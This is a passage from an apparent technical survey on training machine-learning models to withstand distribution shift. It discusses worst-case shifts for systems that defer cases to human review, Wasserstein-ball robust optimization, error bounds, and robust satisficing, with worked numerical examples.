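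Even worst-group accuracy may be the wrong target for deferral. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) found that the worst-case shift for a model's predictions gives extra weight to systematically different people than the worst-case shift for the decisions based on those predictions. The three-level system shows how this can happen. Moving 10 points of probability from low to high cases raises the share of cases on which the system would fail from 2.5 to 5.45 percent, but the unreviewed failure rate falls from 1.0 to 0.95 percent because humans review the high cases. Moving the same 10 points from low to middle cases raises the system's overall failure rate only to 2.85 percent, but raises the unreviewed failure rate to 1.35 percent. A designer who trained against the worst case for prediction would therefore prepare for the first shift, although the second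 is the one that increases unreviewed failures.

One way to choose a better set is to start from the changes a business or hospital expects. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an online retailer whose model predicted which customers would leave. When the true outcomes became known months later, the company discovered that the model had become much less accurate for customers who joined after a marketing campaign. The proposed method searches for the perturbations of training cases that cause the highest loss, within separate limits for changes in inputs and outcomes, and trains on the original and perturbed cases together.

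Outside knowledge can also shape a Wasserstein ball. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that standard balls are often too conservative because they let every input move equally easily. Their method uses other data sets or scientific knowledge to identify the combinations of inputs that carry most of the predictive signal, and it penalizes movement in those directions more heavily. Their results for future populations assume that the signal stays in the same directions. If deployment breaks that assumption, the ball gives the least protection against shifts in the directions that matter most to the model's predictions.

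### Error bounds for the new setting

Much of the earlier theory either assumed no shift or limited the loss under the worst distribution in the set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead limit the excess loss under the particular distribution met in deployment. For ordinary training, their bound is

L · W + estimation terms,

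where L is the slope of the loss and W the distance between training and deployment, as in the slope bound for Wasserstein balls. They give an example to show that the linear dependence on W cannot be improved. For robust training with radius r, the bound is

L · (distance from the ball to deployment) + penalty(r) + estimation terms.

If r is smaller than W, the distance from the ball to deployment is W − r. With a slope of 4 points per unit and the earlier distance of 0.35, the shift contributes 1.4 points to the bound for ordinary training. A radius of 0.2 reduces this to 0.6 points but adds a penalty that grows with r. Robust training has the better bound only if the penalty is smaller than this 0.8-point reduction. A better bound does not prove that the rule is better. Like the slope bound, these bounds do not cover the jump at a deferral threshold.

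Li and colleagues compared this approach with robust satisficing, in which the designer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The designer then looks for the rule whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the forecast. In theory, a ball is better when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, since the radius can match the size. Satisficing can have the better bound when the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

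They tested this on a network of warehouses where demand was higher in deployment than in the training data. Both methods ordered more stock in advance, which reduced emergency orders later. When advance stock was cheap and the designer had greatly underestimated the increase, satisficing had the lower total cost. Its advantage shrank as advance stock became more expensive, and it eventually did worse when the designer had overestimated the increase. A hospital that expects harder cases faces a similar choice when it decides how many reviewers to hire in advance.
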